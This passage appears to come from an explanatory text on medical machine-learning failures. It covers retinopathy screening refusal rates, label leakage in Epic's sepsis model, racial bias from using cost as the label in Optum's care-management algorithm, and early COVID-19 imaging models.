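If all the refused patients travel, the clinic misses almost no cases, but it sends more than twice as many people to hospital as expected from the test score. Specificity for the whole clinic drops from 96% to 76% (0.79 × 0.96), because a healthy person is cleared only if the model accepts the picture and reads it correctly. If none of the refused patients travel, sensitivity drops to 77% (0.79 × 0.97), not much better than the 73% the regional graders achieved on gradable pictures.

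*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) examined a random sample of 4,537 patients screened by Google's system in India, with one picture each. The model rejected 947 of the pictures as unreadable, and a panel of ophthalmologists rejected 596. The panel could therefore read at least 351 (37%) of the pictures the model rejected.

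In the same sample, the model refused 32.5% of pictures from people over 60 and 14.9% from younger people. Suppose that in the invented clinic it refused pictures from 40% of sick patients and 19% of healthy ones. The overall refusal rate would still be 21%, and the score on accepted pictures would still be 97%. But if nobody followed up the refusals, the clinic would find only 58 of its 100 sick patients.

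The example also counts patients, whereas the Thai figure of "more than a fifth" counts images. If each patient had one picture per eye and the model rejected 21% of pictures independently of each other, 38% of patients would have at least one picture rejected. The true share is probably lower, because a dim room tends to spoil both pictures, but it would still be at least 21% with one picture per eye.

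### The trial on live patients

The fieldwork ran alongside a trial that measured the system's accuracy in use. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports that the trial screened 7,940 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020 and analyzed data from 7,651 of them. The model gave its result and a recommendation during the visit. A regional retina specialist also read every picture as a safeguard. A separate panel of specialists supplied the reference answers.

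For disease that threatens sight (severe retinopathy or macular oedema), the model's sensitivity was 91.4%, against 84.8% for the regional retina specialists. Specificity was about the same, at 95.4% for the model and 95.5% for the specialists. On the archive photographs, with a nearly identical target, the model's sensitivity had been 93.6% and its specificity 98.2%. The drop in sensitivity is within the margin of error, but the drop in specificity is not, and it more than doubles the rate of false alarms among people without such disease. Even so, the model did about as well as the specialists.

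The trial referred 2,412 patients (31.5%) for retinopathy, macular oedema, poor eyesight or ungradable pictures. Only about 12% of the archive photographs showed moderate or worse retinopathy, so poor eyesight and ungradable pictures probably account for a good part of the referrals. The trial excluded people whose eyes the nurses could not photograph, so a little of the earlier filtering remained.

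The trial had no comparison group of clinics without the model, so it could not show whether the model made patients better off. In a commentary published with the trial, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, Yuan and Lee (2022) call the expected gains in attendance and efficiency "implied but unproven". They also note that the programme's ordinary graders are not retina specialists, so a cheaper version that relied on those graders to check the model might be less accurate.

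Some evidence for the gain in attendance comes from Rwanda. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases*, a review, reports that 51.5% of referred patients there went to their appointment when they got the result immediately with the help of AI, compared with 39.6% when they had to wait for a human grader. Even with immediate results, almost half of the referred patients did not go.

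### Screening since the trial

The best recent evidence comes from the Indian sample. Brant and colleagues, most of whom worked for Google or its sister company Verily, drew it from 45 sites in Tamil Nadu run by or with Aravind Eye Hospitals, covering January 2019 to July 2023. By then the system had screened about 600,000 people there. On gradable pictures, its sensitivity for severe or worse retinopathy was 97.0% and its specificity was 96.4%. It graded four of the severe cases as only moderate, which is still enough for a referral.

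In India, 20.9% of the sampled photographs were rejected as ungradable, about the same share as in the Thai clinics. Staff took up to three photographs of each eye and used drops to widen the pupils if all three failed. The researchers sampled single photographs, so staff may have taken a better one after some of the rejections. Patients with an ungradable eye were referred. Going by the model's grades in the sample, rejected photographs would have led to more than half of all referrals.

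Brant and colleagues explain that they set the quality threshold high to protect the accuracy of the diagnosis, and that a hospital could in principle choose a different setting. A lower threshold has its own risks, as a trial of a different system shows. Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, installed an Indian company's model at a community health centre in Punjab. Patients sat for at least two minutes in a room darkened by sealing its windows, so that their pupils would widen. The model accepted 682 of 686 eyes, including nearly all of the 50 that human graders judged ungradable, 21 of which had cataracts. It caught 79% of the eyes that needed a referral, but only 26.5% of those with macular oedema.

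Referral also achieved little at that health centre. One month after screening, the team tried to telephone the 64 referred patients and reached 28. Nine of the 28 had followed the advice, but five of those nine had gone to places with no eye care. The most common reason for not going was the harvest.

Google has moved from trials to licensing. *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings* (Google, October 2024) says that partners in India and Thailand will aim to provide six million free screenings over ten years. The Thai partner is Perceptra. *Google, Perceptra offer AI-powered diabetic retinopathy screening* (Nation Thailand, 2025) puts the Thai share at around one million people over the decade. That is about 100,000 a year, fewer than 2% of the roughly six million people in Thailand who now have diabetes. *Google Research at The Check Up* (Hassidim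 and Chou, March 2026) reports more than one million screenings across India, Thailand and Australia, with results in as little as two minutes. None of these announcements gives a refusal rate.

### Data faults and workflow faults

Pictures taken in dim, busy rooms differed from the scans used to train the model. This was a covariate shift, and an example of what Sambasivan and colleagues call physical-world brittleness. Because the model could reject pictures, the shift mostly led to rejections instead of wrong diagnoses. That is safer, but the test could not measure the shift's effect, because an accuracy figure that leaves out rejected pictures barely reflects it. Reporting the rejection rate next to the accuracy, as Brant and colleagues did, fixes the measurement with almost no extra work.

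The workflow faults were the slow uploads, the lack of time for a second photograph and the rule that sent every refused patient to a hospital. A larger or better training set would not have sped up the uploads. The refusal rate was not a great surprise, since the archive study's sample size calculation had allowed for 20% of pictures to be ungradable. The first version of the clinic rules lacked an easy way to deal with patients whose pictures were refused.

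Engineers can address poor lighting by training a model on darker pictures, and clinics can address it by darkening the room and using eye drops to dilate the pupils. *Different fundus imaging modalities and technical factors in AI screening*, a review, cites a study in which dilation cut the share of ungradable photographs from 26% to 5%. But drops take time, and someone has to give them. Only the rule on referrals clearly changed during the Thai study.

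## The Epic sepsis alert

Hospital records, unlike photographs of a retina, reflect what the staff suspect. When doctors suspect a serious infection, they order tests and drugs, and those orders go into the record next to the patient's pulse and temperature. A model that uses the record can score well just by picking up signs that the doctors are already worried. This is largely what happened with a sepsis warning from Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to a large share of American hospitals.

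Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About a third of the patients who die in American hospitals have it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry et al., 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality. Every hospital has the main treatments, antibiotics and fluids. The difficulty is spotting sepsis in time, because fever and a racing heart also occur in many milder illnesses. Federal agencies judge hospitals on sepsis too, which gives managers another reason to want a warning system.

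### How the model spread

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018. It had built the model on 405,000 patient visits from three health care organisations, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The model is a logistic regression that gives every patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 or 20 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score that sets off an alert, and Epic suggested a score between 5 and 8.

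Hospitals could get the model through software they already used, and Epic encouraged them to use it. *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes an investigation by the health news site STAT, which found that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its predictive algorithms. By 2021 the sepsis model had 170 customers, representing hundreds of hospitals.

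### What the label recorded

To train the model, Epic needed to know which past patients had sepsis and when it began. It used billing codes to identify the patients, and it took the start of sepsis to be the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Both choices are understandable. American hospitals bill for nearly every stay, so the codes cost almost nothing to collect, and orders have an exact time, unlike the start of sepsis.

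In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, a doctor there who has helped run much of the research on the model, criticises both the use of billing codes to identify sepsis and the decision to date its onset from when a doctor acts on it. Hospitals and departments bill differently, so codes alone are an unreliable guide to who had sepsis. The timing is the worse problem, because a model that reproduces the label perfectly will predict the doctor's reaction. Patients whose sepsis nobody recognised were labelled as not having it in the training data, just as squares with undiscovered snares were recorded as free of poaching.

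Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* that the model also used antibiotics as an input. They call this label leakage. It differs slightly from ordinary leakage because the antibiotic order is already on file when the model runs. But the order gives the doctor no new information, since somebody has already decided to treat an infection.

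A hypothetical patient shows how this can look like foresight. She arrives at 8:00 with a score of 3. At 10:00 a doctor suspects an infection and orders blood cultures and antibiotics. When the software next updates, the orders raise her score to 7 and trigger an alert. At 14:00 a blood test shows that her kidneys are failing, and she meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A researcher who compares the time of the alert with the time she met the criteria will credit the model with almost four hours' warning, although the doctor suspected an infection before the alert appeared.

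### The Michigan test

Singh and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. They used a definition of sepsis closer to those federal health agencies use, and counted only scores from before sepsis began. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents.

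Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. With the alert set at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases. The precision follows from these counts:

- Cases caught: 2,552 − 1,709 = 843
- False alerts: 6,971 − 843 = 6,128
- Precision: 843 ÷ 6,971 = 12.1%

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
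| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

Staff would have to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Sepsis occurred in 6.6% of all stays, so an alert did not quite double the odds that a patient had it. Doctors were already treating most of the 843 patients with sepsis that the model caught. Only 183 of them had not received antibiotics promptly, or one for every 38 alerts.

Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low cut-off, suitable for a team that wants to flag many possible cases, and that a higher one would give ordinary doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. It also said that hospitals need to tune the model before using it, and that staff might otherwise have missed the 183 patients. A higher cut-off would reduce false alarms, but it would have caught even fewer than a third of the cases, and the AUROC, which covers every possible cut-off, was only 0.63. MedCity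 News (2021) reports that Epic also cited a preprint from University of Colorado Health, where the model had been more accurate than the hospital's existing warning score. Both results can be true, since many of the older scores are poor.

Singh thought the two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it starts, and that Epic's definition was not the one that matters to patients. He did not accuse Epic of miscalculating.

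### Counting only the early predictions

Kamran and colleagues measured how much of the model's accuracy depended on doctors already suspecting sepsis. They used 77,582 Michigan hospital stays from 2018 to 2020, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They evaluated the model three times, using the highest score it had given in each stay up to a cutoff. They moved the cutoff earlier each time, ending with the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis).

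| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row the model does no better than chance, since its precision is 5% and sepsis occurred in 4.9% of the stays. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered at least one of the four things before the patient met the criteria, which is why the second and third rows differ so much.

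Some of the drop also occurs because the record contains less information early in a stay, which would make any model do worse. To check this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no access to doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell by 0.15. As a rough estimate, more than half of the Epic model's drop came from the harder task and the rest from its dependence on orders.

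The evaluation may also have slightly underrated the model. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours of admission, so the model had very little time to give them a high score. Patients who had neither sepsis nor a treatment order could stay for days. Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues explain in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* that longer stays tend to produce higher maximum scores by chance alone. An AUROC just under 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that the model was worse than guessing, though it is much better evidence that the model could not identify sepsis before doctors did.

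A second health system reached the same conclusion from its own data for 2019 and 2020. Its researchers, quoted in Becker's Hospital Review, wrote that the model seemed to predict sepsis "long after the clinician has recognized possible sepsis."

### The revised model

The first version also performed poorly outside Michigan. The 2026 review *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pooled 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering 34 sites and 2.3 million patients. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* puts the sepsis model's average AUROC at 0.65, below the range Epic had reported. An Epic spokesperson pointed out that most of the studies concerned the company's first-generation models.

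Epic released a second version of the model in 2022. The new version replaced the logistic regression with a large set of decision trees and let each hospital retrain the model on its own patients. It also changed the label to Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition. Under Sepsis-3, a patient has sepsis if doctors have ordered both a culture and antibiotics and the patient's organ function has clearly worsened.

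The largest test so far comes from Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Andrew Wong had also led the first Michigan test. They followed 227,091 visits at four health systems, each of which had retrained the model locally. For every system they found the score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
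|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before sepsis criteria met | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before doctors acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The second row shows the real improvement. The first version lost nearly all its predictive ability when Kamran and colleagues cut off its predictions at the first order, while the new version's AUROC falls by about 0.02. On these same patients, the first version's AUROC before the sepsis criteria were met ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

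Epic advises hospitals to ignore the model's scores in the first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. This removed almost a third of the sepsis cases at Michigan. The published accuracy describes only the patients the model could handle, as with the blurred photographs in Thailand.

Sepsis-3 only partly fixes the label, because it still requires a doctor to have ordered a culture and antibiotics. A patient whom nobody treated cannot be recorded as having sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the alerts were live during the study and may prompt a doctor to place the orders that then count as sepsis. Recorded sepsis rates stayed the same after the switch, which suggests the effect was small.

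Dutta and colleagues avoided that circularity at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, by running the new model on 198,494 visits without showing its scores to anyone. They checked the scores against three official definitions of sepsis. The visits contained 5,832 cases by Sepsis-3 (AUROC 0.89), 3,881 by the definition used for public health surveillance (AUROC 0.85) and 2,366 by one based on the rules for hospital quality reporting (AUROC 0.94).

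They also repeated Kamran and colleagues' check. Cutting off predictions at the first culture or antibiotic order made no difference to the Sepsis-3 result, but this was close to guaranteed because the study timed Sepsis-3 from whichever of those came first. Cutting them off at the first lactate order lowered the AUROC to 0.75. However, average precision across all score thresholds rose from 0.24 to 0.38, so the restriction had probably also changed the mix of patients, and it is hard to say how much of the fall in AUROC reflects the model's reliance on doctors.

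Even a good prediction of Sepsis-3 may come too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* reports a survey of 153 clinicians on when they would have started antibiotics in eight real cases. On average, they chose a time seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition.

Alert fatigue, the tendency of staff to stop responding when most alarms are false, remains a problem too. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new model on 31,951 stays at Tufts Medicine, also in Massachusetts, without retraining it locally. When they judged it by each patient's highest score, its AUROC was 0.86, with about six false alerts for each true one. When they judged each hourly score by whether sepsis followed within eight hours,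 the AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one. Many hospitals silence repeat alerts for some hours, but when Tuttle and colleagues simulated this, the AUROC fell further, to 0.53. They suspect that early false alerts often silence later useful ones.

Many hospitals had not switched to the new version by August 2025. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it at that point, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

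### Why results differ between hospitals

In the table for the new model, MetroHealth has the best AUROC and Michigan the worst, but this does not mean that MetroHealth runs the model better. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of the first version that covered more than 800,000 patient visits at nine hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Very sick people often look as though they have sepsis when they do not.

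Because AUROC is an average over pairs, it depends on who the patients without sepsis are. A model might rank a sepsis patient above someone with a sprained ankle 95% of the time, and above a feverish cancer patient 70% of the time. At a hospital where 80% of the patients without sepsis are easy cases like the sprained ankle and the rest are like the cancer patient, its AUROC is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90. At a specialist centre where only 30% are easy cases, the same model's AUROC is 0.78.

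The same pattern appeared at Mass General Brigham, where the new model's AUROC for predicting sepsis within the next eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

The setting matters when comparing Epic's model with its rivals. Duke University's health system developed its own model, Sepsis Watch. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it at a different organisation, Summa Health, in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*. Across 205,005 visits, its AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960 at the four sites. This shows that a sepsis model can perform well in new hospitals, but the sites were emergency departments, where the task is easiest.

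Do and colleagues trained a research model, unrelated to Epic's, on an American intensive-care dataset, then ran it unchanged on 40,132 admissions to intensive-care units at the Charité hospital in Berlin. Its AUROC was 0.84 on held-out American patients and 0.67 on the Berlin patients. The model's inputs included markers for missing measurements, which partly reflect when staff at a particular hospital choose to order tests, and those habits may not carry over to another country. The Berlin data also lacked records of cultures, so the researchers inferred suspected infection from three days of antibiotics, and this different label may explain some of the gap.

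The mix of patients can also change within one hospital. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the first version's alerts before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Three weeks before it, the hospitals had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after it, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts a day, so the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Cancelled operations explain part of the rise, since healthier patients stayed at home. But even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the share would have risen only to 14%. The rest of the rise came from new patients who did set off alerts.

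Nurses at Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020. Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure whether the extra alerts were correct. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model ranked patients about equally well with and without COVID-19, although it raised alerts at very different rates for the two groups. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC, which measures ranking, could therefore have missed the problem its nurses complained about.

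### Whether the alerts help patients

An accurate alert helps patients only if someone acts on it sooner than they would have without it. Epic's spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that sepsis mortality fell by 22% at Prisma Health after it adopted the model, and that Yale cut sepsis deaths by 7%. These figures are hard to interpret because a hospital that starts looking harder for sepsis will also record more mild cases, which can lower its death rate per case even if no more patients survive.

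Epic (2021) also cited an independent study in *Critical Care Medicine*, which found that Epic's warning system led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes, but Kamran and colleagues cite a study that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics. Both results could be right, because an alert that gives a doctor no new information may still speed up an order that is waiting in a busy department.

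The evidence is more favourable for sepsis alerts in general, most of which are simpler than Epic's. The meta-analysis *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies that reported deaths and found that the risk of dying was about 19% lower where hospitals used an alert. Wong, Currey and colleagues did not design their study of Epic's new model to measure deaths.

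## Medical cost used as a measure of medical need

The label for Epic's first sepsis model depended on when doctors acted, so it was often wrong about who had sepsis or when it began. Even an accurate label can be a poor choice. American hospitals widely used another model that accurately predicted how much each patient would cost, but they used it to find the patients who most needed help.

The model was part of Impact Pro, a product of Optum, which is owned by the insurance group UnitedHealth. Hospitals used it to choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. These programmes are expensive, so places are limited. At one large academic hospital, patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and those between the 55th and 97th were referred to their own doctor, who decided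 whether they should join. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans a year.

### Why cost looked like a sensible label

No database records medical need directly, so the developers had to choose a proxy label. Cost was an appealing choice because insurers record it for every claim and sicker people usually get more care. Many hospitals also had a financial interest in what their patients' care cost. Government Technology describes contracts that make doctors and hospitals bear part of the financial risk of that care.

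The rest of the industry also used cost. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity check as a label, because it reliably measures how much care people use.

But people can be ill without using much care. A patient has to get time off work, find transport, see a doctor who takes the complaint seriously, and trust the doctor enough to accept treatment. Poverty makes several of these steps harder, even for people with insurance. Trust matters too. In a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, those with a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care. If one group gets less care for the same illness, its medical bills will make it look healthier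 than it is.

### What the hospital's records showed

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), had the model's inputs and scores along with the patients' later health and costs, a combination outsiders rarely get for a commercial product. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary care patients at the academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The model used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. They measured health mainly by counting the active chronic conditions in each patient's medical record.

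| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of chronic conditions | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Average yearly cost | $8,442 | $7,540 |
| Cost in the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the following year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions at the 97th percentile of scores | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Black and white patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same medical costs. But at the score that guaranteed a place in the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. Their blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia were also worse at equal scores, so the gap does not depend only on how doctors record diagnoses.

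Care for Black patients cost more on average than care for White patients, but the gap was much smaller than their health would lead one to expect. Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year than that of White patients with the same number of conditions. Black patients also had fewer operations and specialist visits, and more emergency visits and dialysis.

These findings come from a single hospital, but a national survey shows a similar pattern. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) reports average yearly spending of about $4,000 for Black respondents and $5,900 for White respondents. Among the highest spenders, Black respondents were considerably sicker than White ones.

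The study's best-known estimate is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of patients who qualify automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure came from a simulation that replaced White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used the conditions patients turned out to have, which no model could know in advance, and did not bring in sicker White patients from below the cut-off. The researchers' own experiments with other labels showed that a real model would not get near 46.5%.

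### A perfect prediction of the wrong thing

An invented town has two equally ill groups of 100 people. Group A lives near the hospital and receives $2,000 of care a year for each chronic condition, while Group B lives further away and receives $1,500. The care programme has 20 places.

| Chronic conditions | People in each group | Cost per person, group A | Cost per person, group B | Average cost |
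|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 10 | $10,000 | $7,500 | $8,750 |
| Four | 20 | $8,000 | $6,000 | $7,000 |
| One | 70 | $2,000 | $1,500 | $1,750 |

The 20 sickest people are the ten in each group with five conditions. A model that predicts everyone's cost to the dollar would rank group A's patients with five conditions first, then group A's patients with four ($8,000), and then group B's patients with five ($7,500), so all 20 places would go to group A.

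The only thing wrong with the model is its target, which is cost instead of need. The model would get a perfect test score, because the held-back records also contain costs. Ten times as many records would produce the same ranking, and a better algorithm would not help, because the model already predicts cost without error.

More generally, if a group receives a fraction a of the usual care for its illnesses, its members are 1/a times as ill as other people with the same predicted cost. For group B, a is 0.75, so its members are a third sicker at any given score. The hospital's figures fit this roughly. A shortfall of $1,801 on an average cost of $8,442 means that Black patients received about 18% less care than White patients with as many conditions. That would make them about 21% sicker at equal scores, compared with the 26% the researchers found at the cut-off. (Real costs do not rise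 in exact proportion to the number of conditions, so a close match would be a coincidence.)

In this town, a model that predicted cost less accurately would be better at finding the sickest people. If the developers gave it only each person's number of conditions, without past spending or addresses, it could predict only the average costs in the last column. Those predictions would be wrong for everyone, but the model would still pick exactly the 20 sickest people.

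Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, found the same effect in the synthetic copy of the data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict cost. One used 150 inputs, including past spending and demographics, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size, the smaller model identified more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year and selected more Black patients.

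They also proved a general version for linear models. Adding an input makes predictions of the true outcome worse if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, it is related to the proxy but is either unrelated to the true outcome or related to it in the opposite direction. Living near the hospital is such an input in the invented town.

Rode and Leida (2020), in *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*, report a similar result for two cost models that the actuarial firm Milliman sells and that do not use past cost as an input. They compared 135,247 Black Medicare patients with as many White patients of similar ages. In the top 3% of one model's scores, Black patients had an average of 21.5 chronic conditions and White patients had 21.7. Milliman was testing its own product, and the study counted only conditions that appeared in insurance claims. Removing an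 input such as past cost helps only if the remaining inputs describe illness equally well in both groups.

### What happened when the label changed

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two thirds of the hospital's data, identical except for the label, and tested them on the rest. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. Each row describes the patients whom one model placed at or above the 97th percentile:

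| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The model trained on chronic conditions selected patients who together had 41% more illness than those selected by the total-cost model, and nearly as much avoidable cost. It did worse mainly at selecting patients with high total spending.

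Doctors made many of the enrolment decisions, so they had a chance to correct the original scores, but they changed little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2%.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. By one measure, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then retrained the model with the same inputs and a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This test used stored records, and Obermeyer and colleagues described putting better labels into the product as a goal for a later round of development.

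### When cost is the right target

Optum answered that the study had confirmed its model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do," as NBC News' *Racial bias found in widely used health care algorithm* reports. The model does predict cost well, and cost is the right label for some purposes, such as setting an insurer's budget for next year. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) separates developers who want to reduce total spending from those who use cost as a stand-in for need, and suggests a different label for the second group, such as the number of chronic diseases.

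Predicting total cost is harder to defend for a care programme, even one meant to save money. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, such programmes save money by preventing some emergencies but raise spending on primary care and help at home. A hospital that wants savings should therefore predict avoidable cost, and a model trained on avoidable cost was better at finding it than the model trained on total cost.

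Using cost to measure need also causes problems in payment formulas, where it seems most natural. The American government pays private insurers to cover older and disabled people through Medicare Advantage, and it bases the payments partly on past spending patterns. If a group has received too little care, a formula that accurately predicts its spending will provide too little money for its future care. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) describes a study of 4.3 million Medicare beneficiaries that tested two corrections. One built fair-spending targets for racial and ethnic groups into the formula, and the other kept the formula unchanged and adjusted the payments afterwards.

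### Health records have gaps too

A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because a condition enters the record only after someone diagnoses it. If doctors in the invented town had recorded only four of the five conditions of group B's sickest patients, a label based on recorded conditions would rank those patients level with group A's patients who really had four. That ranking would still be too low, though better than the one based on cost. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore probably understated the disparity, since patients who receive less care are likely to have more undiagnosed illness. Labels from past fraud investigations have a similar gap, as the Amsterdam case will show.

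The choice of label can make a large difference when predicting diabetes. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, labelled people as diabetic if they had either a positive blood test or an earlier diagnosis. They warn that a label based on diagnosis alone could underestimate risk in groups with less access to care. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) reports this underestimate in models trained only on diagnoses. It corrects the problem with a model in which the threshold for a diagnosis depends on whether the person has insurance. This model predicted true diabetes better than ordinary regression, but it needs a rough estimate beforehand of how much insurance affects diagnosis.

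Coots and colleagues accept that cost was a poor label here, even though they are sceptical of many fairness complaints about medical algorithms. They argue that forcing equal selection rates or equal error rates on different groups can harm everyone, including the patients it is meant to protect.

A programme can also change the label that the next model learns from. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) reanalysed the released synthetic data and found that 38% of patients with many chronic conditions did not show up as high-cost. Among the 452 patients enrolled in the programme, the same figure was 13%. Enrolled patients may cost more because nurses watch them closely and arrange more care, though they also differed from other patients to begin with.

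None of these studies measured whether patients became sicker because the model did not select them. Several randomised trials of care management for high-cost patients have since found no effect on emergency visits, hospital stays or total costs. If the programmes do little, patients lose less by missing out on one than the 2019 study implied. The number of conditions might then also be the wrong label, since hospitals want to predict who will benefit.

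### Developers and regulators since 2019

New York's regulators told Optum to stop using the algorithm or provide evidence against the study, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. They wrote that relying on past spending appeared to favour White patients, who had more access to care.

Researchers have since looked for ways to detect a bad label before building the full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested a method called AEquity on the same data. Using 1,024 patients (about 3% of the records), half of them Black, AEquity could identify the least biased of the three labels in the table above. The method works only if someone has already thought of a better label and collected it for those patients.

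Some companies still defend using cost as a measure of need. In *Finding the Right Five Percent*, Bacaj (2026) calls projected cost a "practical proxy for clinical severity" and argues that machine learning makes it more useful by predicting it more accurately. Bacaj is an executive of Conifer Health Solutions, which provides care management and related services to more than 250 organisations. The article does not compare how ill different groups are at equal predicted cost, and in the invented town the most accurate model left group B with no places.

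## COVID-19 detection from chest images

A model can rely on irrelevant features even when its target is right and most of its training labels are correct. In 2020, hundreds of teams trained models to recognise COVID-19 in chest images. Many of these models probably learned to recognise the hospital, the patient's age or the lettering on the film.

Researchers had good reason to try detecting COVID-19 from chest images. Laboratories could not keep up with demand for RT-PCR, the test that detects the virus's genetic material, and some results took days. As *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* points out, almost every medical centre has an X-ray machine, which produces images quickly and cheaply. Some early studies also suggested that CT scans, which combine many X-rays into cross-sections of the chest, caught cases that RT-PCR missed.

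For *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, a review they kept updating in the BMJ, Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) had found 34 diagnostic models based on medical images by 7 April 2020 and 75 by 1 July. Many had near-perfect scores. One had an AUROC of 0.996 on a test set in which the patients with COVID-19 were Chinese and the comparison patients were American. Another detected all 11 cases in its test set.

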